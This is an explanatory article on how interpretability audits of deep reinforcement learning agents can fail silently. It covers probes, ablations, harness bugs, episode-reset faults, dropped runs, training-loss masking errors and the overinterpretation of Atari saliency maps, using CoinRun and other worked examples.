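# Reliability of interpretability findings in deep reinforcement learning

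## What an audit of a trained agent measures and how it can fail silently

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to make decisions by trial and error. The network, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Training adjusts the network's connection weights so that it earns more reward. The designers choose the reward but not what the network learns in order to get it, and nobody can read that directly from the weights. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining, for example, which parts of the screen affect the agent's choices, what its internal units track, and whether it plans. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining such agents.

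An audit investigates a trained agent and ends in a claim about what the agent has learned. It relies on both software and statistics, and either can be wrong while the results still look plausible.

### A small game and its vocabulary

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and pits, and finishes by touching a coin, which in the ordinary game is always at the right end. A program generates each new level. At each time step, the agent receives an image of part of the level and picks an action, such as running right or jumping.

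Saulières gives the standard description of such a problem, which has four parts: a set of states $S$, each a full description of the game at one moment; a set of actions $A$; a reward function $R(s,a)$; and a transition function $p$ that gives the probability of each next state. In CoinRun the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects, with each reward usually multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a coin worth 1 point is worth about 0.82 if the agent needs 200 steps to reach it. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent keeps to its policy. Many agents learn an estimate of this function alongside the policy, and in CoinRun the estimate is in effect a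 forecast of whether, and how soon, the character will get the coin.

The picture shows only part of the level, so the agent has an observation rather than the full state. Some agents make up for this with a recurrent state, a set of numbers that the network carries from one time step to the next as memory. A rollout is a record of the observations, actions and rewards at each step of a run. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run, including the network's starting weights, so two runs with the same code and different seeds give different networks.

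CoinRun also shows why researchers examine the internals of an agent that already plays well. When the coin is always at the right end of the level during training, "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earn the same reward, so training scores cannot distinguish them. In a replication of an earlier experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) tested the agent with the coin in the middle of the level. The agent ran to the end and typically ignored the coin. But an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere.

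### Five steps from rollout to claim

Suppose an auditor asks whether a CoinRun agent represents its distance from the coin. The audit has five steps: run the agent, record activations, compute a statistic, compare it with a null, and state a claim.

The auditor runs the agent on a few hundred levels and saves the rollouts. The choice of levels can decide the outcome of the audit. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is at the right end, so the distance to the coin and the distance to the end are nearly equal on every frame, and no later analysis of these rollouts can separate them. The auditor may also be using the wrong version of the game. CoinRun has more than one version, and an agent trained on one may receive somewhat unfamiliar images from another without the code raising an error or warning.

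The harness is the code that runs the agent, stores its activations and computes the scores. An activation is the number that a unit inside the network outputs for a given input. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot policies, describes the usual procedure, which is to feed each observation from a set of trajectories into the network, collect the activations at each layer, and pair them with labels for the quantity of interest. In the CoinRun audit, the label is the true distance, which the harness takes from the game's internal variables. The harness may pair activations with labels that are one time step off, read the wrong layer, or fail to clear the recurrent state between levels, and the arrays will still have the right shape and the analysis will still run to the end.

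The statistic then reduces the recording to a number, such as the correlation between one unit and the distance, or the accuracy with which a fitted formula predicts the distance in levels not used to fit it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes it the first principle that results depend on the method of measurement. Swapping activations between inputs, for example, can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and which score they use. An auditor who tries several layers, units and scores and reports only the best result is publishing one of many audits.

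The null is what the measurement would look like if the claimed effect were absent. A p-value is the probability, if the null were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If they test 1,000 units that have nothing to do with the coin, about 50 will pass that threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration of this error, in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions responsive to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper repeats the exercise with a language network whose weights are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the network's activations correlated at p < 0.05 with whether the review was favourable, but only without a correction for the number of tests.

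Correcting for multiple tests does not help if the null is the wrong one. Our auditor might shuffle the distances at random, but a CoinRun agent mostly runs right, so a count of elapsed time steps would easily beat that null. Using an untrained network as the null instead tests whether training added anything to what the picture already contains. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) has a behavioural version of the same problem. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the remaining 3.63 points may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Watching the agent showed that it was not pursuing the coin, since it carried on right past it.

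The p-value for the difference between the two percentages depends on how many levels were tested. If each percentage came from 1,000 levels, a standard test would give p of about 0.10; with 10,000 levels each, p would fall below one in a million. The second result would be strong evidence that the agent outperforms blind rightward movement, but no evidence that it seeks the coin, because coin-seeking was not the alternative hypothesis being tested.

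*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an audit's claim can fail. The estimate may be noisy, varying with the seed or the data. Even the best explanation of the chosen type may fit the network poorly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Or the quantity measured may not be the one in the claim, as when a researcher extracts a concept from a network's activations and reports that the network computes it. More data reduces the first problem but not the last. An auditor who tests a CoinRun agent only on ordinary levels and writes that "the agent represents its distance from the coin" has made the last mistake, because the measurement fits distance to the end of the level just as well.

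### Decodable, used, necessary

Many errors in interpretability claims come from confusing three properties of information, each of which requires a different kind of evidence. Information is decodable if an observer can extract it from the network's activations. It is used if the network's later computation depends on it, so that changing the information changes the behaviour. It is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it.

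A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The simplest probe is linear, $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and the researcher fits $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples. Good accuracy on fresh examples supports only the claim that the quantity can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives two reasons for this limit. The probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the quantity, and later layers may never use the information even if it is there. For example, a CoinRun network receives the whole picture, so its early layers probably retain the background colour whether or not it affects any of the agent's jumps.

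A saliency map is a heat map of how strongly each part of the input affects an output. It is often computed from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. A saliency map can support the claim that an output depends on a region of the screen, which is some evidence that the network uses that region. But a bright patch over a coin does not establish that the network treats it as a coin, or as something to collect. Whether saliency maps reliably show even which regions affect the output is a separate question.

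To get evidence that a network uses a representation, a researcher has to intervene on it. Activation steering means adding a vector to the activations while the network runs, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers often obtain $v$ by subtracting the activations in one situation from those in another. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) steered an agent that moves through mazes containing cheese. Subtracting a "cheese vector" made the agent ignore the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but qualitative evidence suggested that it did so only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position, so the vector seemed to represent cheese at that location more than cheese in general. Such steering is evidence that the network's later layers respond to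 the direction $v$. With a large $\alpha$, it is weaker evidence that they rely on $v$ in normal play, because the activations may take values that normal play never produces.

An ablation removes a component. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish three common forms: replacing the activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on a different input. The choice matters. If a unit normally hovers around 5, zero is a violent disturbance, and the agent may stumble because the next layer has received nonsense. Barez and colleagues turn the idea into a score,

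$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance after ablation}}{\text{performance before ablation}},$$

with both performances averaged over inputs. If an agent finishes 90% of levels intact and 45% after an ablation, the score is 0.5. A large drop supports the claim that the behaviour needs the component. It does not establish what the component does. Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap with zebra finches: silencing one song region abruptly disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a passing deficit, because the sudden silence disturbs circuits downstream. They report something similar in artificial networks, where later components can partly compensate for an ablated one, to a degree that varies with the input.

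Probes can find information that a network doesn't use and miss information that it does, and both errors can occur in the same network. *Causality $\neq$ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image network that counts objects. In its final layer, probes accurately extracted the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts between images did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a researcher relying only on probes would have picked the wrong layer.

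### Silent failures and wrong negatives

*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) calls a failure silent only if it is invisible in the reported numbers, so that even a careful reader of the results cannot detect it. Most bugs are easier to notice because they crash the program or produce an impossible result, such as an accuracy of 140%. A small p-value does not rule out a silent failure. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a limit on model calls deleted work mainly from one arm of a comparison, and the clean statistical result reflected the harness instead of the models. The experiment's code now halts when it cannot measure.

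A silent failure can produce a false positive, which is a report of something that is not there, or a false negative, which is a report that something is absent when it is present. False negatives tend to get less scrutiny because "we looked and found nothing" sounds modest, even though it is a strong claim. An auditor who writes that an agent does not represent the coin is making a claim about every layer, every form of encoding and every situation, usually based on one failed probe or one ablation that had no effect.

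Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. The information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe. An ablation that has no effect is also inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another route. Rollouts can also lack the variation that a probe needs. For example, if the coin never changes height, no probe can learn to predict its height. If a recording fault puts the labels far enough out of step with the activations, it will hide a real signal. Before giving a null result much weight, the auditor needs a positive control, a case where the quantity is known to be present and the same code finds it.

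### Why agents are harder to audit than image classifiers

Researchers developed most of these tools on networks that sort images or process text. An image classifier receives pictures one at a time from a fixed set, and its answer to one does not affect the next. An agent's situation differs in several ways.

A trained agent's policy determines what appears in its rollouts, so two agents audited on the same levels supply different evidence, and situations that an agent avoids hardly appear. For example, a CoinRun agent that reliably jumps over pits yields almost no frames from inside one. Failures that do occur can also dominate the dataset. *CoinRun* shows its agent stuck against the right-hand wall, jumping, with the coin behind it, and a long stretch of this fills a dataset with nearly identical frames.

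Successive steps are correlated because each frame closely resembles the one before. A thousand frames from ten levels carry far less independent information than a thousand frames from a thousand levels, so a p-value that treats the frames as independent will be too small.

Changing an activation in a classifier alters one answer, but changing one in an agent alters an action and, through it, every later observation and action. Within a few dozen steps, the agent may be in a state it never encountered in training. A collapse in score may then reflect the unfamiliar state more than the component under study. If the agent has a recurrent state, the disturbance can also persist in memory after the intervention stops.

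*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that changing only the random seed can leave an agent's test performance the same but change what it does outside its training conditions. An audit of one network is therefore evidence about that network. A claim such as "agents trained on CoinRun represent the coin" is about a population of agents, and auditing a single seed gives a sample of only one.

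## Harness faults that change the result without an error message

The number of levels and seeds in an audit matters only if the harness recorded the runs correctly. Li and colleagues published a log of the bugs in their own harness, along with the numbers they had to withdraw. They were auditing benchmarks for language models, not the internals of game-playing agents. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on 200 items from each of five public safety benchmarks and tested whether the scores changed when they should. Relabelling the answer options or rewording a question should leave a score roughly the same, while reversing the point of the question should usually change it. After they fixed the harness, the verdict changed for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

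### Five kinds of fault in one benchmark audit

The log covers only silent failures, which are faults that are not visible in the reported numbers. It includes a fault only if it occurred in the authors' own code and some concrete disclosure could reveal it. Five classes of fault met these conditions, and the authors do not claim that the list is complete.

Their statistic is a ratio. For each kind of edit they averaged the absolute change in an item's score, $|\Delta|$, and then divided the change under reversals by the larger of the changes under cosmetic edits:

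$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{reversal}}|}{\max(|\Delta_{\text{format}}|,\ |\Delta_{\text{wording}}|,\ 0.01)}$$

The 0.01 prevents division by zero, but it also makes the result look better when cosmetic edits never reach the model, because the denominator then falls to its minimum.

Some edits never reached the model. One of them changed the style of the option labels by writing the new style into a field of the test item. The authors had updated an older piece of code to read this field when it built prompts, but the scoring code, in a separate file, built its own prompts without it. The older code left the prompt unchanged for only 0.2% of format edits to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and 1.8% of those to BBQ, a test of social bias. The scoring code left it unchanged for all of them. A reader would have concluded that formatting does not affect the models' answers.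 To expose the fault, an auditor has to compare the exact text that the scorer passes to the model with and without the edit.

An earlier version of the harness let the models answer in free text and searched the text for a valid answer. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, it found one for only 44% of items and marked the other 56% wrong. Format edits changed how the model phrased its answers, which changed how often the search succeeded. The resulting changes in score would have looked like sensitivity to formatting. The authors withdrew these numbers and now compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

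The scoring rules contained three faults. One was in the loading code for CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version. The code marked the stereotyped version as correct, so Mistral's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when the model had almost always preferred the stereotype. Another was in TruthfulQA's loader, which listed the correct answers first and so gave an advantage to any model that leans towards early options. Qwen scored 1.000 until the authors shuffled the answers.

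They introduced the remaining scoring fault while repairing the lost edits. On ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises toxic text, the new scorer compared the probabilities of two answer words but requested only the model's 50 most likely words. Usually neither answer word was among them, so the scorer gave both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common answer. Cosmetic edits then had an effect of exactly zero and reversals an effect of 0.2. That gives a ratio of 20, although the scores mostly did not depend on the model's output. The researchers found the fault only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

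The error bars were also wrong. The harness resampled original and edited items separately, even though an item's two versions share much of their noise. This discards the covariance term in the variance of their difference, $\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$. The only evidence of how much this mattered is one interval, 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5, from a model that the authors later dropped. They have no comparable figure from after the repair.

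The last class of fault is misinterpreting a result, which fixing the code does not prevent. Qwen's answers on BBQ did not change at all when the authors swapped the demographic groups in the questions, which is how a fair model should behave. But Qwen scored 0.34 on a test with three options, barely above guessing, so the lack of change may equally mean that the test was measuring nothing.

One codebase and ten combinations are too few to show how often audits go wrong, and Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about the five benchmarks. But faults can arise in the same way in audits of agents, where the auditor also edits something, passes it through several layers of code and reads a score. The code can drop the edit, and the scorer can give the behaviour the wrong score. Intact and altered runs on the same level also need to be paired, just as test items do.

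### An ablation that never runs

The lost edit has a direct counterpart in work on an agent's internals. In a constructed example, an auditor wants to know whether a CoinRun agent needs a certain unit. To ablate the unit, the auditor attaches a hook to its layer. A hook is a function that the deep-learning library calls whenever the layer runs, and it can replace the layer's output. This one should set the unit to zero. But the harness plays its levels with a copy of the network, and the auditor has attached the hook to the original, which never runs, so the unit is never set to zero and the code raises no error.

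Suppose the intact agent finishes 450 of 500 levels. If the harness fails to apply the ablation, a second run with the same levels and random numbers also finishes 450, and the necessity score is $1 - 0.90/0.90 = 0$. The auditor then reports that the agent does not use the unit, even though the unit was never ablated.

If zeroing a unit leaves the action probabilities identical on every frame, this suggests that the hook is not working or that the unit was already outputting zero. Zeroing an active unit almost always changes the probabilities at least slightly, even if no action changes. But if the agent samples its actions with fresh random numbers, the two runs can differ even when the hook does nothing. The second run might then finish 444 levels, a plausible-looking drop of 1.2 percentage points (95% interval about −2.6 to 5.0).

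The auditor can expose the fault by counting the hook's calls and comparing the layer's output immediately before and after the hook. Both measurements have to come from the run that produces the score. Li and colleagues would have passed this test on their older code path, where 99.8% of the TruthfulQA edits were applied. Ablating the whole layer is a useful positive control, because if the agent still finishes 90% of levels, the hook is not working. This control would not detect a hook that works but zeroes the wrong unit.

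### Faults between the environment and the network

An agent's harness also carries observations, actions and rewards between the environment and the network. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) examined 761 posts and issues from Stack Overflow and the issue lists of four software frameworks, and extracted 27 real faults of 11 types. These included failing to detect the end of an episode and failing to reset the environment afterwards. Of the 19 researchers and developers they then surveyed, 58% had encountered undetected episode endings and 63% had encountered missing resets, while 53% had encountered missing resets and considered them minor and easy to fix.

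People post questions about faults they have noticed, often because an agent would not learn, so a collection of these questions probably under-represents silent faults that leave the learning curve intact.

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on 2,787 posts and repository records, focusing on people who use ready-made training libraries. Only six of the 11 fault types appeared again. The new types include faults that arise when someone runs a finished agent. For example, a setting determines whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. If that setting is wrong, an auditor studies a different policy from the one that training produced.

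Thomas and colleagues also list missing normalisation of observations. Many training programs rescale each input to $x' = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation during training. They treat the omission as a training fault, but an auditor can also introduce it later by loading the network's weights without the file that holds these values. Suppose a walking robot's height has $\mu = 1.2$ metres and $\sigma = 0.1$ metres. During training, the network received heights of 1.1 and 1.3 metres as −1 and +1. Without the rescaling, it receives 1.1 and 1.3, which on its own scale correspond to heights of 1.31 and 1.33 metres, so the auditor may conclude that height hardly affects the agent. Comparing the agent's return in the audit with its return at the end of training would probably expose this fault, because the robot would walk badly.

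A normal return does not rule out a fault. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training program. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, and altered one field in one way in each run. They replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros, values from the previous step or values from a neighbouring environment. They also rounded values, skipped steps, and invented, omitted or mislabelled the ends of episodes. Some runs contained a single wrong value, while in others 1% or all of the values were wrong.

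They then compared several checks. A learning-curve check required the reward to rise by a fixed amount during training. A seed-spread check flagged a final return more than three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free seeds. An episode-record check compared the number, lengths and returns of episodes recorded at the environment with those in the trainer's log. A step-ledger check compared the two sides' records of what they had sent and received at every step. The table shows how many runs, out of three seeds, each check flagged on the pendulum task when every affected value was wrong.

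| Fault | Learning curve | Seed spread | Episode record | Step ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions set to zero | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stale actions | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Stale observations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Stale rewards | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rounded observations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Time limits labelled as true endings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The outcome checks did worse when fewer values were wrong. Unless every value was wrong, the learning-curve check flagged at most 10% of faulty runs on any task, and the seed-spread check at most 21%. Ordinary variation between seeds hides the effect of these faults. On the pendulum task, one wrong value moved the final return by a median of 15 points, while the returns of fault-free seeds had a standard deviation of 11.

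Gou and Lu kept a step ledger in 585 faulty runs on three of the tasks. The ledger flagged every faulty run and located the first wrong value, and it raised no false alarm in 81 runs without such a fault. They point out that this result follows in principle from their definition of a boundary fault as a difference between the two sides' records. Their tests show that the comparison works in practice and adds little training time, a median of 3% on the pendulum task. A ledger cannot reveal an error inside the environment itself.

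The researchers also ran the finished policies in undamaged environments. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both the learning-curve and the seed-spread check, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free seeds. The study used simulated tasks with frequent rewards and a single training program, so harder tasks may suffer more. The result is reassuring for someone who wants a working controller, but less so for an auditor, who relies on the record of the run, because that record can be wrong even when the agent performs well.

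The same kinds of fault occur in released software. Version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, had a bug in its episode statistics. In one of the modes for restarting episodes, the statistics omitted the first reward of every episode after an environment's first. When Gou and Lu ran test episodes with a return of 15 over 5 steps, the log recorded a return of 14 over 4 steps. They also list a bug in Tianshou, a training library, that lost the rewards an agent earned while its opponent was moving. Another bug they list caused a multi-agent program to train on the padding steps of dead agents as if they were real experience.

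### Where one episode stops and the next starts

Researchers usually run many copies of an environment in parallel, and each copy restarts after its episode ends without waiting for the others. Older versions of Gymnasium replace the last observation of an episode with the first observation of the next one and move the original to a separate field (Farama Foundation, *Vector*). The library's maintainers call this same-step resetting. The default is now next-step resetting, which leaves the final observation in place and restarts the environment one step later (Farama Foundation, *Source code for gymnasium.vector.vector_env*). The blog post *The Value of Autoresetting* by pseudo-rnd-thoughts explains that the choice changes both the observations and the value estimates in the stored rollouts.

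An auditor who assumes the wrong reset mode will make few errors on average, but those errors can fall on the rows the audit depends on. If episodes last 200 steps, same-step resetting puts an unexpected image in one row out of 200. In an audit of what happens when a CoinRun character touches the coin, that is the row the auditor needs, and in every episode it shows the start of a different level. The auditor may conclude that reaching the coin has no effect on the network's activations, although the network never received the image of the character touching the coin. With next-step resetting, one row per episode instead holds an action that had no effect because the environment was restarting.

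The documentation may not settle which reset mode applies. *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*, from the robot simulator ManiSkill, fixes the mode as same-step. But ManiSkill's documentation describes the same wrapper as resetting on the next step, in text that appears to come from Gymnasium. Printing the rows around the end of one short episode shows what the code does.

The reason an episode ended matters too. When a walking robot falls over, the episode has truly ended and no further reward is possible. When the clock runs out, the robot could have gone on. Training programs often learn values by looking one step ahead, and they should do so unless the ending is a true one:

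$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the value that the network should learn to output, $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. In an invented example, the robot never falls and earns 1 point per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 200 steps. Without the time limit, its expected return would be $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If the program treats the time limit as a true ending, the target at the last step is 1 instead of 100. If the observations are also identical at every step and don't include the elapsed time, the network must output the same value for all steps. That value satisfies $V = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{199}{200}V$, which gives about 67. An auditor who compares 67 with 100 might report that the agent expects to fall, when the low value comes from the faulty targets.

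Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* mentions this value error as a consequence of not looking ahead at time limits, and Thomas and colleagues include wrongly set ending and timeout flags in their set of real faults. Returns are a poor way to find the error. In Gou and Lu's experiment, mislabelling every time limit on the pendulum task triggered neither the learning-curve check nor the seed-spread check at any of the three seeds. An auditor can instead log terminations and timeouts separately and confirm that the program looks ahead after a timeout.

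### Labels that slip by one step

An indexing error can also make an agent appear to have an ability that it lacks. In another constructed example, a simple agent has two actions, run and jump, and a recurrent state that stores only the last action carried out. An auditor tests whether the agent chooses an action before the next picture arrives, which would suggest planning. The test should pair the action $a_t$ with the recurrent state at the start of step $t$, before the new picture. But the harness saves the state at the end of its loop, after the agent has acted and stored $a_t$. Every row therefore pairs $a_t$ with a state that already contains it, so a probe appears to predict the action with 100% accuracy.

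Actions in games tend to persist. Suppose that at each step the agent switches from running to jumping with probability 0.05, and from jumping to running with probability 0.2. It then jumps on 20% of steps, so a probe that always answers "run" is right 80% of the time. The best possible accuracies are as follows.

| Action that the probe predicts | State saved at the right time | State saved one step late |
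|---|---|---|
| Previous action, $a_{t-1}$ | 100% | 92% |
| Current action, $a_t$ | 92% | 100% |
| Next action, $a_{t+1}$ | 86% | 92% |

Even with the correct recording, accuracy for the current action is 92%, because the agent repeats its last action on $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 92\%$ of steps. This beats the 80% from always guessing the most common action but requires no foresight, so the auditor also needs a stronger baseline.

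Trying several offsets, as in the table, does not expose the fault, because an agent that chose its actions one step ahead and stored them would produce the same numbers as the late recording. The auditor can distinguish these cases by having a random number generator choose between the two actions with equal probability, just before the game carries out the choice. No agent can have stored an action chosen this way, so the correct recording gives 50% for the current action, while the late recording still gives 100%.

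### Runs that disappear from the score

A harness may record every step correctly and still lose whole runs. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents, mostly ones built on language models. None reported the number of runs that had failed, crashed or dropped out next to the headline score. Of the 51 scoring procedures in these repositories (one repository had two), 11 included such failures in the score, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 9 logged them elsewhere. Libraries can also treat the same failure differently. If the code that computes the reward crashes, the training library Verifiers assigns a reward of zero, so a bug in the reward code looks like bad behaviour by the agent. One training path in TRL, a Hugging Face library, marks the value as missing instead.

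Dropping failed runs is especially risky in an ablation study, because the ablation may cause the failures. Suppose an intact agent finishes 90 of 100 levels. After an ablation, it finishes 45, fails 5, and gets stuck in the other 50 until the harness stops the run. If the harness discards the stopped runs, the ablated agent's result becomes 45 of 50 levels, or 90%. The necessity score is then 0 instead of 0.5, and the auditor again concludes that the agent does not use the component. The auditor can catch this error by comparing the number of runs started with the number scored in each condition.

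### Training that did not do what its settings promised

Some audits compare an agent before and after further training, and the training itself may have failed silently. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes such a fault with Qwen3.5, a language model, in the training of an agent that operates web pages. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate recorded episodes. It should learn only from the tokens (word fragments) that an agent produced, and not from the web pages that the agent was reading. A mask $m_i$ is therefore 1 for the agent's own tokens and 0 for all others, and the training program minimises

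$$L = \frac{\sum_i m_i \ell_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the prediction error on token $i$. TRL finds the agent's tokens by looking for markers in the template that formats the conversation, and Qwen3.5's template has no such markers. Some versions of TRL stop with an error. Otherwise the mask is zero for every token, the run continues, and the model learns nothing.

If every mask entry $m_i$ is zero, no tokens contribute to the loss, and a researcher might conclude that the recorded episodes contained nothing useful or that this kind of training leaves a network's internals unchanged. A line of code that stops the run unless $\sum_i m_i > 0$ exposes the fault. Verma warns that the loss curve can look plausible without such a check. However, a loss over no tokens is either zero or undefined, so someone who checks its value as well as the curve's shape should notice the fault.

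A wrong weight is harder to spot than a missing one. According to Verma, one combination of settings in TRL causes a later stage to multiply a single number per episode by a table with a column for every token. The software copies the number across all the columns without raising an error, which in effect multiplies the episode's weight by its length. An episode of 2,000 tokens then counts ten times as much as an equally successful one of 200 tokens. If the trained agent favours answers of a certain length, a researcher may wrongly attribute that to the reward. Working through two short episodes of different lengths by hand would expose the multiplication.

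*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports another bug in TRL, where the code used an average over the whole sequence instead of a separate correction for each token. The loss fell normally even though the updates to the network were wrong. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the specification of the language model DeepSeek-V3. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed it. A small test with known answers could have, but only if somebody had derived those answers from the specification rather than the code.

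### Baselines that are too low

A comparison can also go wrong because the harness scores the baseline too low. Masters and colleagues cite two evaluation programs that gave the same language model, LLaMA-65B, scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The programs used different prompts and extracted the answers differently.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on improving the reasoning of language models through reinforcement learning. Some of the papers had reported surprising improvements with random rewards or a single training example. In most of the seven, they found it unclear how much the training had achieved, because the reported scores of the models before training were far below those in the official Qwen releases or other standardised evaluations. The LessWrong version of their post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations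 Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, adds that several models were worse after training than before it when the untrained models were evaluated correctly. The remedies it lists are correct answer formats, better extraction of answers, the recommended sampling settings and worked examples in the prompt.

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems but gives only 70% of its correct answers in the form that the harness recognises. Its measured score is 42%. If training then teaches it only the required form, the score rises to 60%, and the 18-point gain looks like better reasoning. An interpretability researcher who compared the model before and after training would be looking for the source of an improvement in reasoning that did not occur. Scoring a sample of the model's earlier answers by hand would expose the error.

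Even with a correct baseline, a change in behaviour may be unrelated to what the reward was meant to teach. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested training algorithms on a choice between two options that were equally good on average. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, behaved as expected. GRPO, which is common in language-model research, drifted towards whichever option the model had favoured before training.

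## Heat maps of what Atari agents attend to

A saliency map can mislead even when the code that produces it works correctly, because researchers often draw a larger claim from it than it supports. Most work on saliency maps for agents uses Atari 2600 games. The agent usually receives the last four frames as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels and chooses among a few joystick actions. Researchers commonly say that the agent "attends to" the bright regions of the map.

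### How the maps are computed

For each frame, the network outputs one number per action. In some agents these numbers are logits, which the softmax function turns into action probabilities. In others they are Q-values, each of which estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes that action now.

A Jacobian map plots the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. If $f_a$ is the output for action $a$ and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the pixel's saliency for that action is $|\partial f_a / \partial x_i|$.

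A perturbation map uses larger changes than the slight ones behind a gradient. The researcher blurs a small disc of the picture, runs the network again and measures how far the outputs have moved. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, give a formula equivalent to

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(f_a(I) - f_a(I'_\lambda)\big)^2,$$

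where $I$ is the original picture and $I'_\lambda$ is the picture with a blurred disc around pixel $\lambda$. The researcher repeats this at regular intervals across the frame and interpolates between the results.

Suppose an agent's logits for left, right and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5, so the ball's saliency is $\tfrac12(0.36 + 0.04 + 0) = 0.20$. Blurring the score display raises all three logits by 1, which leaves the agent's action probabilities unchanged because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The score display's saliency is still $\tfrac12(1+1+1) = 1.5$, so the map shows it as more than seven times as important as the ball.

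An object map gives each object one value, which is the change in the Q-values when software paints over that object in the background colour. The software finds objects by comparing the frame with stored images.

### From bright regions to claims about behaviour

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers use these maps. They started from 90 papers that cited the main types of map, including those from attention units built into the network. In 11 of the papers they found 46 claims about agents that rested on a map. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

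For one of those three, the researchers collected samples from extra runs of the game. For the other two, they altered the game image. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, heat maps had suggested that an agent was memorising positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside its usual path. The agent left the pellet uneaten and continued as before, which supports that interpretation.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One concerned Seaquest, a submarine game, and held that the agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. They recommend writing every claim in a fixed form:

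$$\text{concepts } X \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned representation } R, \text{ resulting in behaviour } B.$$

An auditor can then change $X$ in the game and check whether the saliency and the behaviour change as the claim predicts. They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as blurring, alters pixels but not the game state, and can produce images that the game never would. A semantics-preserving intervention alters the game state but keeps the concept under study intact, for example by mirroring the whole scene. A fat-hand intervention also alters the concept, often by accident. For instance, moving the player's character changes its distance from everything else on the screen. Saliency maps mostly rely on distortions, whereas claims about tunnels, enemies or scores concern the game state.

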